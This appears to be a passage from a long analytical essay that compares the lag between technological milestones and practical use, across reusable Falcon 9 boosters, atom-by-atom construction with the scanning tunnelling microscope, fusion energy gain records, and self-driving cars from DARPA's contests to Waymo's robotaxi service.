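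In March 2017, 15 months later, SpaceX launched a used booster for the first time, carrying a satellite for the Luxembourg company SES, which had taken no part in the 2015 landing. Used boosters flew on five of the 18 Falcon 9 launches that year, so the lag to first service was between one and two years. Since 2021 they have flown on more than nine in ten Falcon 9 launches. Used boosters passed a tenth of all orbital launches worldwide by 2020 at the latest, so if that is the relevant market, the lag to wide use was no more than five years.

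Launches also became more frequent. Falcon 9 flew seven times in 2015. Its 700th launch took place on 31 October 2026, according to a video summary reposted by SunkenCiv (2026) in *Sequel to Space Race Gets Real*. The rocket first landed successfully on its 20th flight, so about 680 launches have followed in less than eleven years, or more than 60 a year.

SpaceX's rivals were much slower. Blue Origin was the first other company to land a booster from an orbital launch, which it did with its New Glenn rocket in November 2025, almost ten years after SpaceX. In October 2026 Isaacman was still saying that China would have reusable rockets "soon". A forecast of regular booster reuse within two years would have been right for SpaceX but wrong for the industry as a whole, which had not reached that point after a decade.

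The most important difference from Apollo was that SpaceX already had customers. Orbcomm had paid for the December 2015 launch, and SpaceX attempted to land the booster after it had finished its work for Orbcomm. A crash would have destroyed only a booster that other companies would have thrown away anyway. SpaceX could therefore practise on flights that customers had paid for, while each Apollo landing needed its own public funding. SpaceX later became its own largest customer, needing hundreds of launches for its Starlink internet satellites. Much of the growth since 2019 comes from Starlink, so that growth overstates how much reuse increased demand from other buyers.

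The 2015 Falcon 9 landing could also make the next flight cheaper, since a recovered booster can replace a new one, but only if preparing it to fly again costs less than building another. The shuttle was a discouraging precedent. The Space Task Group had expected it to carry people and cargo on a "routine aircraft-like basis". NASA did recover and reuse the shuttle, but it needed so much work between flights that it flew only 113 missions, about five a year, before China first sent a person into orbit in 2003. On the day of the Falcon 9 landing, outsiders knew that SpaceX had customers and frequent launches, but not what it would cost to refly the booster, so they couldn't tell from the landing alone whether Falcon 9 would do better than the shuttle.

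## What followed the first moving of single atoms?

Unlike the cost of reflying a booster, the slowness of building something atom by atom was clear from the first newspaper reports. In April 1990 the physicists Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, at an IBM laboratory in San Jose, California, published a picture of the letters "IBM" spelled out with 35 xenon atoms. The letters were 5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) tall. Arranging the atoms in 1989 had taken 22 hours, or about 38 minutes per atom.

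### How the microscope moves an atom

Eigler and Schweizer used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer had invented at IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1981. It moves a sharp metal tip back and forth a few atomic diameters above a surface. Electrons cross the gap by a quantum effect called tunnelling, producing a current that increases a hundredfold when the tip moves one atomic diameter closer (Lutz and Gross, 2020, *30 Years of Moving Individual Atoms*). A control circuit raises and lowers the tip to keep the current constant, so the tip follows the bumps of the surface. A computer turns the tip's changing height into a picture of the atoms.

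The same circuit can be used to drag an atom. *Process for Repositioning Atoms on a Surface Using a Scanning Tunneling Microscope* (Eigler, 1992) describes how to do this in four steps for xenon on platinum. The operator first finds the atom by imaging the surface with a very weak current. The operator then sets the current 20 times higher, which makes the circuit lower the tip by roughly two-thirds of an atomic diameter if the hundredfold rule holds. At this distance, the tip attracts the atom strongly enough to pull it sideways without lifting it off the surface. The operator moves the tip to the new position and then restores the weak current, so the tip withdraws and leaves the atom behind. Eigler compared each move to getting a ping-pong ball across an egg carton.

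Xenon atoms bind so weakly to metal that they would drift away at room temperature, so Eigler cooled the microscope with liquid helium to 4 kelvin (−269 °C). An ultrahigh vacuum kept stray gas off the surface, and the mounting limited unwanted tip movement to about a hundredth of an atom's width. According to IBM's *Nanotechnology*, he first moved an atom under control on 28 September 1989 and wrote "DID IT!" in his notebook.

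### What people expected

IBM announced that the discovery would make many commercial applications possible. In Deseret News' *IBM builds its logo from the atoms up*, scientists predicted that computers could store data more than a million times more densely than was then possible, and that chemists could make molecules to order. Van (1990), in *Scientists Learn How to Move Individual Atoms*, wrote that chips might someday hold 2 million times more hardware, and imagined car bumpers made of a new material as flexible as rubber and as tough as steel.

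Predictions with dates came a little later. The Christian Science Monitor's *Moving Atoms One by One* (1991) suggested that nanometre-scale electronic devices could become practical by the end of the decade. Platt's *Nanotech* (1993), in the magazine Wired, reported on a much bolder plan by Ralph Merkle of Xerox and the engineer Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of nanotechnology. They wanted to build robot arms small enough to assemble almost any product molecule by molecule, and Merkle thought there could be real results in "maybe twenty years". He didn't expect to get there with Eigler's instrument, and said that using it to handle molecules was "like trying to build a wristwatch with a sharpened stick". In a prediction archived by Elon University, Drexler expected molecular-sized devices around 2015, based on the general trend in miniaturisation.

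Several people who knew the technique well were more cautious. Eigler told Van that practical applications were still distant. Harold Hess, a physicist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, told reporters in the week of publication that he expected the technique to be more useful for basic research than for commerce.

### A successful research instrument

Hess was right. Lutz and Gross, who both work at IBM, call the scanning tunnelling microscope the "workhorse" of nanoscience. But it began to spread before the logo. IBM introduced a handheld version in 1985, and Binnig and Rohrer won a Nobel Prize for the microscope in 1986. Eigler and Schweizer added a new use for an instrument that many laboratories already had, and other researchers quickly adopted that use. By April 1991 a team at Hitachi in Tokyo had written "PEACE '91" in even smaller letters, and researchers in Germany had made three-atom structures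 at room temperature in a fraction of a second. For research laboratories, the lag to first service was probably no more than a few years.

Physicists used the technique to build structures they could not have studied otherwise. In 1993 Michael Crommie, Christopher Lutz and Eigler arranged 48 iron atoms on copper in a ring they called a quantum corral. Electrons on the copper surface bounced off the ring and formed standing waves inside it, which the microscope made visible.

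Devices were harder to build. *An atomic switch realized with the scanning tunnelling microscope* (1991) described a switch that moved one xenon atom back and forth between the microscope's tip and a nickel surface, and presented it as the prototype of a new class of very small electronic devices. But the tip, one of the switch's two contacts, was part of a microscope the size of a table. In 1997, Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* reported that practical applications were still scarce.

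### A kilobyte of atoms

The forecast about data storage came true in one respect. Kalff, Rebergen and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory*, built a memory of 1,016 bytes at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. They covered copper with a grid of chlorine atoms with some gaps, and used the tip to make neighbouring atoms hop into the gaps. Each bit was a chlorine atom next to a gap, and the order of the two stood for 0 or 1. The memory stored 502 terabits per square inch, about a thousand times the density of the best hard disks of the time. Scientists in 1990 had hoped for a millionfold advantage, but hard disks had improved greatly since then.

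The problem was speed. Reading a block of 64 bits took about a minute and rewriting it about two, so the whole kilobyte would take roughly two hours to read and four to rewrite. Reading a terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary laptop drive, would take about 240,000 years. Kalff and colleagues thought faster electronics could raise the reading speed to about a million bits per second, still around a thousandth of the speed of a hard disk. They gave no similar estimate for writing.

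The memory also had to stay cold. Its bits were stable for at least 44 hours at about −196 °C, which is much easier to reach than the temperature of Eigler's experiment but still impractical for an office computer. In *Atomic Scale Memory at a Silicon Surface*, Bennewitz, Crain and colleagues had earlier tested a room-temperature design that stored each bit as the presence or absence of one silicon atom. They, too, described reading it with the microscope as slow.

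Software has since taken over much of the operator's work. The Delft program already recognised the gaps, planned their routes and built each new block in about ten minutes without help. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) went further and used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to adjust the voltage, current and speed while the tip moved carbon monoxide molecules on copper. The system built an artificial version of graphene, a honeycomb sheet of carbon, and measurements confirmed that its electrons behaved like those in graphene. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026) cites several similar projects, including programs that repair a damaged tip. Automation lets the microscope run overnight with fewer mistakes, but the tip still moves one atom or molecule at a time.

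### The arithmetic of building atom by atom

A milligram of carbon contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ atoms. Placing them at one atom a second would take about 1.6 trillion years, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. At the pace of the IBM logo, it would take over 2,000 times as long. Finishing in a year would require 16 billion tips, each placing 100 atoms a second without a pause.

Anyone could have done this calculation in April 1990 and seen that building a car bumper with a single tip was absurd. The performance gap was much smaller for computer chips, which need less material, but chipmakers had a faster method. They project a pattern of light onto silicon, which prints a large number of features at once. This method took them from about a million transistors on a chip in 1990 to many billions today, and it met much of the demand for denser chips without anyone placing single atoms.

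The calculation matters less for a product that needs only a few atoms placed exactly. In 1998 the physicist Bruce Kane proposed a quantum computer whose qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, would be phosphorus atoms inside silicon. Schofield, Fisher and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers have pursued this idea in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices*. The researchers coat silicon with hydrogen and use the microscope's tip to remove hydrogen atoms at chosen spots. They then add phosphine gas, which reacts with the bare silicon and leaves phosphorus there, and cover the phosphorus with a new layer of silicon.

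Researchers first placed individual phosphorus atoms in this way in 2003. They made a transistor from a single atom in 2012 and an integrated circuit in 2022, and *An 11-qubit atom processor in silicon* (2025) describes a processor with 11 qubits. Schofield and colleagues think current methods could produce the control and sensing parts for about 1,000 qubits. But they say it is not quite possible yet to control both the number and the exact position of the phosphorus atoms in each qubit, which the most reliable processors would need.

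The Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing, founded in 2017, is trying to turn these processors into a business. In an October press release, Silicon Quantum Computing (2026) called itself a pioneer in "atomic-precision manufacturing". Its founder, Michelle Simmons, discussed the approach the following month with Johnston (2026) in *Taking an atomic approach to silicon quantum computing*. Regular use of the company's processors by outside customers would count as first service, about 35 years after the IBM logo. Wide use is much further away. Nobody makes a tenth of the world's chips or stores a tenth of its data by placing single atoms, so for the markets that people described in 1990, atom placement is a censored case with a lag of more than 36 years.

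### Could many tips or self-assembly close the gap?

Supporters of atomic manufacturing reply that many tips would work in parallel, so each could be slow. The best evidence comes from the silicon work, where a tip can now remove about 100 hydrogen atoms a second with full precision. Schofield and colleagues report that engineers have mounted a tip on a tiny silicon actuator, which scans about ten times faster than the usual equipment and takes up much less room. The next steps are to use two tips, and then an array of four or nine.

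An array of nine tips would be far too small. According to one estimate in the same roadmap, based on how writing speed usually falls as resolution improves, a single tip would need more than 200 hours to pattern a square micrometre. At that rate, one tip would take about 23,000 years to pattern a chip of one square millimetre, and even 10,000 tips would need more than two years. Each tip also needs its own control circuit and has to stay sharp, although the metal atoms at its end can move about even at room temperature.

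Merkle and Drexler's more radical answer was for the arms to build copies of themselves. Their design contained about 4 million atoms, so an arm that placed one atom a second could copy itself in about 46 days. After 34 doublings, a little over four years, there would be 17 billion arms. If such an arm were possible, the first one's slowness would hardly matter. But their arm existed only as a computer simulation, and Edward Wolf, the former head of a nanofabrication centre at Cornell University, told Platt that "we have no idea how to do 3-D assembly". More than thirty years later, Schofield and colleagues still treat mechanical assembly of this kind as a future possibility and call its speed problem "daunting".

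Self-assembly, in which atoms or molecules arrange themselves, has worked better. The chlorine grid in the Delft memory formed by itself when the researchers evaporated copper chloride onto warm copper, so the tip had to move only the gaps. But atoms settle into chemically stable patterns, which are usually regular and therefore carry little information. Kalff and colleagues still needed the tip to write each bit, and they couldn't use 12% of the blocks because of defects and dirt on the surface.

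Manufacturers may also be able to use the tip once and copy the result. Researchers at Zyvex Labs in Texas have used a tip to make patterns for stamps with lines as narrow as 6 nanometres, and a factory could press such a stamp many times. However, those lines are about 16 silicon atoms wide, so the copies lose the single-atom precision of the original method. Extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers already use, can remove hydrogen from a large area of silicon at once, but its expected resolution is about 8 nanometres. Schofield and colleagues suggest using light for the wiring and a tip for the qubits. When they wrote, nobody had made a quantum device with the light-based method.

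## What have fusion records told us about fusion power?

Every fusion experiment so far has used far more electricity than a power station could have made from its heat. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. Record experiments usually fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, at around 100 million °C or more. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a thin plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber for seconds at a time. In laser fusion, a laser pulse implodes a tiny capsule of fuel, which burns for less than a billionth of a second before flying apart.

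### Three meanings of gain

Gain is the energy that comes out divided by the energy that goes in, so it depends on where each is measured. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, define three versions. Scientific gain is the fusion energy divided by the energy that reaches the plasma or the laser target. Wall-plug gain is the fusion energy divided by all the electricity the machine draws to make and hold the plasma. Engineering gain is the electricity a power plant sells divided by the electricity it feeds back to run itself.

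Two efficiencies connect the first version to the last. One is the share of the electricity that reaches the plasma or target as heating, and the other is the share of the heat that a turbine turns back into electricity, which is about 0.4 for steam:

engineering gain = turbine efficiency × heating efficiency × (scientific gain + 1) − 1

The formula adds 1 to the scientific gain because the heating energy also becomes heat that the turbine can use. An engineering gain of zero means the plant makes just enough electricity to run itself.

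On 5 December 2022, researchers at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fired 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of laser light at a target and got 3.15 MJ of fusion energy, a scientific gain of about 1.5. But the laser drew about 300 MJ from the grid, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022), so the wall-plug gain was about 0.01. NIF has no turbine, but even with one it would have returned less than 1% of the electricity it used.

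Headlines reported the energy gain relative to the laser light alone. Physics World's *National Ignition Facility demonstrates net fusion energy gain in world first* is typical, and the official announcement, the US Department of Energy's *DOE National Laboratory Makes History by Achieving Fusion Ignition*, used the same comparison. There are good reasons to use it: the US National Academies had chosen that test for laser fusion in 1997, long before anyone passed it, and it measures the physics without penalising the researchers for an inefficient laser based on 1980s technology. The researchers could have reported an even more flattering gain of about 10 by counting only the energy that reached the fuel capsule, about 0.25 MJ.

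Scientific gain, though, leaves out most of what makes generating electricity from fusion difficult. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant needs a scientific gain of about 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers, which waste more electricity. They use "Kitty Hawk moment", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight, only for a wall-plug gain of 1. The 2022 shot reached about a hundredth of that.

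### The records and what people forecast

The table compares the best-known results with forecasts or official targets from about the same time. Most of the output and gain figures come from Wurzel and Hsu (2025), *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

| Experiment | Fusion output | Scientific gain | Forecast or target for fusion power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, UK, January 1958 | mistaken claim | close to zero | commercial power in about 20 years |
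| TFTR, US, November 1994 | 11 MW | 0.27 | demonstration plant by 2025, commercial plant by 2040 |
| JET, UK, October 1997 | 16 MW | 0.63 | commercial power around 2050 |
| JET, December 2021 | 59 MJ | 0.33 | British prototype plant by 2040 |
| NIF, US, December 2022 | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 | "a few decades" of research (Livermore), plants in the 2030s (US government) |
| JET, October 2023 | 69 MJ | 0.37 | British prototype plant by 2040 |
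| NIF, April 2025 | 8.6 MJ | 4.13 | power for Microsoft by 2028 (the startup Helion) |

ZETA was a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. Its physicists had detected neutrons, which fusion produces, and the centre's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90% certain that they came from fusion in a hot plasma. Within months the team found that electric fields in the unstable plasma had accelerated some of the nuclei into each other, so the neutrons were not evidence that the plasma as a whole was hot enough to produce them. Wurzel and Hsu put its temperature at only about 1 million °C. Physicists often measure progress by the triple product, which is a plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and the time it holds its heat. ZETA's was about 500,000 times too low for the fusion energy to match the heating.

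By the mid-1990s physicists had closed most of this gap. In 1995 the triple product in TFTR, a tokamak at Princeton, was almost 900,000 times ZETA's. The US government's 1991 energy strategy called for a demonstration plant by about 2025. But Congress then cut the fusion budget, TFTR closed in 1997, and the country still has no demonstration plant.

Many fusion researchers blame a lack of money for missed dates like this one. A 1976 US plan gave dates for the first demonstration plant that depended on the budget, much as the Space Task Group did for Mars. The largest budget would produce a plant in 1990 and the smallest would never produce one. Actual spending soon fell to about the lowest level. Lack of money probably explains part of the delay, but it is hard to say how much because nobody has tested the assumption that the engineering would have gone to plan.

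JET, a European tokamak in England, reached its best gain, the ratio of fusion power to heating power, in 1997. That gain was 0.63 with about 26 MW of heating, but it is often given as 0.67 because some accounts count only 24 MW. No other tokamak had beaten it by 2025. JET's last records were for total energy, and the final one, 69 MJ, is roughly the energy in two litres of petrol. Total energy rose because the pulses lasted longer, while the gain was little more than half the 1997 figure. The researchers were rehearsing long pulses for ITER, a much larger tokamak under construction in France, and were not trying to raise the gain. Someone who followed only the headlines would have seen new records and missed that the best tokamak gain had not improved for a quarter of a century.

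Laser fusion was also much harder than its inventors expected. John Nuckolls, who proposed the method at Livermore in the 1960s, first thought it would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. It took two million, as Livermore's director, Kim Budil, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). Around 2010, *The Path To Inertial Fusion Energy*, by Moses of Livermore, described a campaign to ignite the fuel reliably by the end of the 2012 financial year, with expected gains of 10 to 20. Moses also forecast a demonstration power plant by the mid-2020s and widespread fusion power around 2050.

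NIF missed the 2012 goal, and by 2016 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US nuclear weapons programme and funds NIF, doubted that the laser could ever ignite the fuel. The laser did so in 2022. Experts had therefore been first too optimistic and then too pessimistic about the physics, while every power plant forecast whose date has passed was too early.

Thomas (2022), in *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal*, reported that all the speakers at the announcement of the 2022 result avoided suggesting that a simple path to practical power was now open. Budil said "we're very distant from that right now". The Department of Energy had set its target of the 2030s for both a pilot plant and commercial use before the experiment, and had based it mainly on magnetic fusion.

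Fusion power is a censored case by the two milestones because nobody has sold any fusion electricity. By late 2026, the lag to first service had already reached about four years from the NIF shot and about 29 from JET's best gain. Like the scanning tunnelling microscope, NIF's laser became a better research instrument long before it could lead to the product in the headlines. The shot served NIF's main purpose, which is to provide data for maintaining nuclear weapons. Researchers used neutrons from the 2022 shot itself to test materials. In October 2025 they exposed weapons-grade plutonium to a 3.6 MJ shot, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026).

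### From the 2022 shot to a power plant

A fusion power plant would need a much more efficient laser than NIF's, which turned about 0.7% of its electricity into light on the target in 2022. At that efficiency, the scientific gain would have to be about 365 to break even on electricity. With a 10% efficient laser, the break-even gain is 24, and a gain of 100 would let the plant sell about three units of electricity for each one it fed back.

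Moses thought a gain of 60 to 70 would be enough. This is roughly consistent with Wurzel and Hsu's figure of 100, because Moses assumed a 12% efficient laser and a blanket of material around the chamber in which further reactions add 25% more heat. Multiplying 65 by 0.12 and 1.25 gives about 10, which is also Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb for gain times efficiency.

NIF's best shot so far, on 7 April 2025, produced 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, which is still well below either figure. Even with a 10% efficient laser, a plant using that target would make only a fifth of the electricity it needed. Livermore plans to raise the laser energy to 2.6 MJ, which could produce more than 30 MJ of fusion energy. With the same 10% efficient laser, that would supply about half of the electricity the plant needed. NNSA (2026) approved the upgrade in April for weapons work.

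The plant would also have to repeat the shot continuously. Moses gave NIF's rate as about one shot every 10,000 seconds, while a power plant needs 10 to 20 a second. For each shot, the plant would have to clear the chamber, inject another target and hit it with every beam to within about a tenth of a millimetre. Most NIF shots do not ignite anything, and only eight had a scientific gain above 1 in the 28 months up to the April 2025 record.

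A laser fusion power plant's equipment would have to survive rapid firing for years. Even at NIF's slow firing rate, debris has damaged the optics, and Livermore has lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ while it refurbishes them. In February, Brunton (2026) described the limit as temporary in *National Ignition Facility Update*. NIF's record fusion yield of 8.6 MJ still stood in March, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026).

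Each target also has to cost less than the electricity it produces. If a plant sells 1,000 MW and fires ten times a second, each shot yields about 28 kilowatt-hours for sale, worth about $1.40 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That revenue has to cover the building, the laser and the staff as well as the target. Moses cited models in which a factory could make targets for 20 to 30 cents each. *How will you make fuel targets cheaply enough*, by the laser fusion startup Inertia, sets a limit of $1. It estimates that a NIF target costs hundreds of thousands of dollars when the cost of the whole fabrication programme is divided by the few targets it makes. At $100,000 each, a day's supply for the 1,000 MW plant would cost about $86 billion.

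This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, since NIF's targets are expensive largely because so few are made. Moses put the cost of materials at less than 5 cents per target, and mass production has made other intricate objects cheap. But nobody has yet mass-produced fusion targets to the required precision.

A forecaster could have done most of this arithmetic in December 2022, because Physics Today reported the 1% wall-plug figure on the day of the announcement, along with the need for mass-produced capsules, continual firing and a supply of tritium.

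### Have new magnets and private money changed the outlook?

The best argument that fusion is now closer is that stronger magnets allow smaller tokamaks, which should be cheaper and quicker to build. At a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, the fusion power from each cubic metre of plasma rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. ITER's field is about 5.3 tesla at the centre of the plasma. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company in Massachusetts, is building a much smaller tokamak called SPARC with a field of up to 12.2 tesla, which would give about 28 times the power per cubic metre at the same pressure ratio.

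The stronger field comes from magnets wound with a type of ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987 that works above 90 kelvin. CFS tested its first large magnet of this kind in 2021, 34 years after that discovery, and then raised $1.8 billion. Shankland (2026) wrote on the company's behalf in August, in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that CFS had tested 13 of the main production magnets, with very similar results. This is good evidence that CFS has solved what reviewers thought was SPARC's hardest problem.

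In late August 2026, CFS expected to start operating SPARC "in coming months", and its chief executive called the machine about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). SPARC's designers are aiming for a scientific gain above 10, and Wurzel and Hsu list 2027 as the projected date for its high-performance results. ITER, which aims for a gain of 10, now plans to start using deuterium and tritium in 2039, four years later than previously scheduled.

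Helion still plans to supply Microsoft with electricity in 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Its machine fires in pulses, and the company intends to recover electricity directly from the magnetic field as the plasma expands, without steam. This could greatly reduce the gain it needs. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that a plant with 95% recovery and 90% efficient heating could sell electricity at a scientific gain of only 0.5. Recovery efficiency would then matter more than gain, and Helion would have to achieve the required efficiency in repeated operation within about two years.

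Investors have become much more interested in fusion. Startups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and the number of companies has doubled in five years to more than 50. The companies are trying many designs, and some chose theirs for low cost even though other designs have performed better in experiments. But every experiment on Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 list that achieved an appreciable gain took place at a publicly funded laboratory.

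Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, accepts that the physics has improved and is confident that a pilot plant could make more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s. He expects such plants to need about ten years of testing, which puts a commercial reactor around mid-century. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects substantial fusion power within a decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most, which no grid operator would buy. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, warns that a failure inside the plasma chamber could shut a plant for months. Most designs also need to breed their own tritium, which researchers have done only in the laboratory.

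SPARC's first headline will probably be about a gain of 1. With Wurzel and Hsu's typical efficiencies for magnetic fusion, a plant with that gain would make only a little over half the electricity it used. At a gain of 10, it could in theory sell two units of electricity for each one it used. A gain of 10 would be much stronger evidence than a gain of 1, though it would not address Abdou's worry about repairs or show how long the machine could run.

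A working plant would also have to become cheap. Nobody has built one, so estimates of how fast costs could fall rely on other technologies. Economists usually measure the rate as the percentage by which cost falls each time total production doubles. Going from one plant to 128 takes seven doublings. If costs fell by 20% each time, roughly the rate for solar panels, the 128th plant would cost about a fifth as much as the first, but at 5% it would still cost about 70% as much. Large, complicated plants tend to be nearer the lower rate, so a forecast that assumes fusion costs will fall as fast as solar's needs to justify that assumption.

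### Why fission took less time

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial nuclear chain reaction in Chicago Pile-1, a stack of graphite and uranium. It produced about half a watt, so judged by output alone, it looked even further from a power station than NIF does.

The Soviet Union connected a small reactor at Obninsk to the grid in 1954, and Britain opened the much larger Calder Hall station in 1956, about 12 to 14 years after the Chicago pile first ran in 1942. The pile was a wartime secret, so it could not influence public expectations until the US government published an account in August 1945, 9 to 11 years before the two plants entered service.

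The difference arises mainly because a fission chain reaction keeps itself going. Each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others, so operators do not have to heat the fuel to millions of degrees or keep supplying energy to it. Fermi's team could raise the power by letting the number of neutrons grow, and the practical limit was how fast engineers could remove the heat. Less than two years later, the first large reactor at Hanford in Washington state started up, with a design power of 250 million watts. Fusion researchers have struggled to achieve each increase in gain, a problem fission did not have once the pile worked. Heat from fission could also drive ordinary steam turbines.

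Fission had military customers too. The US government wanted plutonium for bombs and then engines for submarines, and both required reactors that ran for long periods. Military money therefore paid for much of the engineering that power companies later needed. NIF also has a military customer, but weapons researchers want single intense shots, so their money does much less to develop a laser that fires ten times a second.

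Even with these advantages, fission spread slowly. Although world nuclear capacity grew roughly eightfold in the 1970s, nuclear power didn't supply a tenth of the world's electricity until the early 1980s, about 40 years after the Chicago pile and 26 after Calder Hall. If a commercial fusion reactor arrives around 2050, as Cowley expects, and fusion then spreads as fast as fission did, it will reach the same share in the mid-2070s. If the startups open commercial plants in the mid-2030s, fusion would reach that share around 2060 at the same pace.

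## What followed DARPA's driving and robot contests?

Twenty-five years passed between the first long automated drives in 1995 and the first driverless taxi service open to the public. It took this long even though the roads, vehicles and passengers already existed, which should have made self-driving cars easier to deploy than fusion power. About halfway through that period, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three driving contests that many people now regard as the start of the industry.

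### The long drives of 1995

In autumn 1995, Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the Bundeswehr University Munich took a Mercedes saloon about 1,000 miles from Munich to Denmark. Computers using camera images steered, accelerated and braked for about 95% of the distance, at up to roughly 110 miles an hour on German motorways. The longest stretch without human help was nearly 100 miles.

A few months earlier, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University had ridden from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. Their program found the centre of the lane from painted markings, road edges and ruts. Jochem recalled in Crowe's *Back to the Future* (2015) that they had built the system in about four months for under $20,000. It did less than the Munich car. The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to the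 Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*.

The program steered 98% of the distance, leaving 52 miles to a person. It had trouble with newly paved roads that had no markings, with low sun and with shadows. An alert driver can take over in such places, so the system could already have helped drivers, but a driverless taxi has to handle every mile.

The first products helped drivers. Pomerleau and Jochem founded a company that sold a version of their program to warn drivers of commercial vehicles when they drifted out of their lane. In Europe, Daimler lost interest and cut Dickmanns's funding, according to Roos, a writer for the History website. In the US, Congress approved $650 million for research into automated highways in 1991, according to the car news site InsideEVs, but the government withdrew its support later in the decade.

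Pomerleau recalled in Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) that the team had expected fully autonomous driving to take another 10 to 20 years, until 2005 to 2015. Because he was recalling this 20 years later, it is weaker evidence than a forecast printed in 1995. In the same article, he correctly predicted that commercial autonomous vehicles were five or ten years away.

### Three races without pedestrians

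In 2000 Congress set a goal for a third of the US military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. DARPA hoped prizes would attract new people to the problem, so it offered $1 million to the team whose car finished a desert course fastest without a driver or remote control.

| Contest | Course | Cars in the final | Finishers | Conditions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | none | traffic, pedestrians |
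| Grand Challenge, October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, one of them over the time limit | traffic, pedestrians |
| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | about 60 miles on a closed air base | 11 | 6 | pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights |

The best car in 2004, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after 7.4 miles. Nineteen months later, Stanford University's car Stanley completed a similar course in just under seven hours and won $2 million. Its lasers could detect flat ground only a short distance ahead, so its software learned what that ground looked like in the camera image and looked for similar ground further away. The longer range let the car drive faster.

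Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file with almost 3,000 points along the route and a speed limit for each part, so the teams did not have to find their own way. Officials also paused cars by radio to keep them apart.

The 2007 contest was much closer to ordinary driving. Robot cars had to merge, give way at junctions and park, sharing the course with each other and several dozen cars driven by professionals. Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won at an average of about 14 miles an hour. Two of the other robots collided at low speed. But there were no pedestrians, and the human drivers all knew they were in a robot contest.

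The results showed very fast progress, from no finishers in an empty desert in 2004 to six finishers among traffic in 2007. The list of conditions missing from the 2007 contest was also public, and it included much of what makes a city street difficult.

### From the contests to paying passengers

Google started its self-driving car project in January 2009, 14 months after the last race. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, set it up and recruited Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team. In 2016 the project became Waymo, a separate company that, like Google, belongs to Alphabet.

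In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of the project's cars. Two years later Waymo began regularly testing cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. This first service came 13 years after the Urban Challenge, 15 after Stanley's win and 25 after the drives of 1995.

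Waymo then grew quickly, though its growth slowed. It reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025, a fivefold rise in 11 months. Over the next 11 months the number only doubled, to 500,000 in March 2026. Waymo has published no higher figure since. In mid-November it was still claiming more than half a million, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting service, which estimated from the growth in cars and miles that the true number was between 550,000 and 700,000.

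The Miami Herald reported in the spring that Waymo aimed to reach a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. FutureSearch considers this very unlikely. Official data from California, Waymo's largest market, also suggest slower growth. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than in April.

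Motorways, where the 1995 drives had seemed successful, are part of the reason. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, thirty years after those drives. It suspended them across the country in May 2026 after its cars had trouble at construction zones, and brought them back gradually from late July. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had again entered an active construction closure, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). Waymo again paused freeway rides in all its markets.

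Nusca reports Waymo's claim that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. Regulators can believe this and still object to a particular kind of mistake, especially one that Waymo has already tried to correct. The comparison is possible only because Waymo has driven so far, since serious crashes are too rare to measure over a few thousand miles, let alone the 60 miles of the Urban Challenge.

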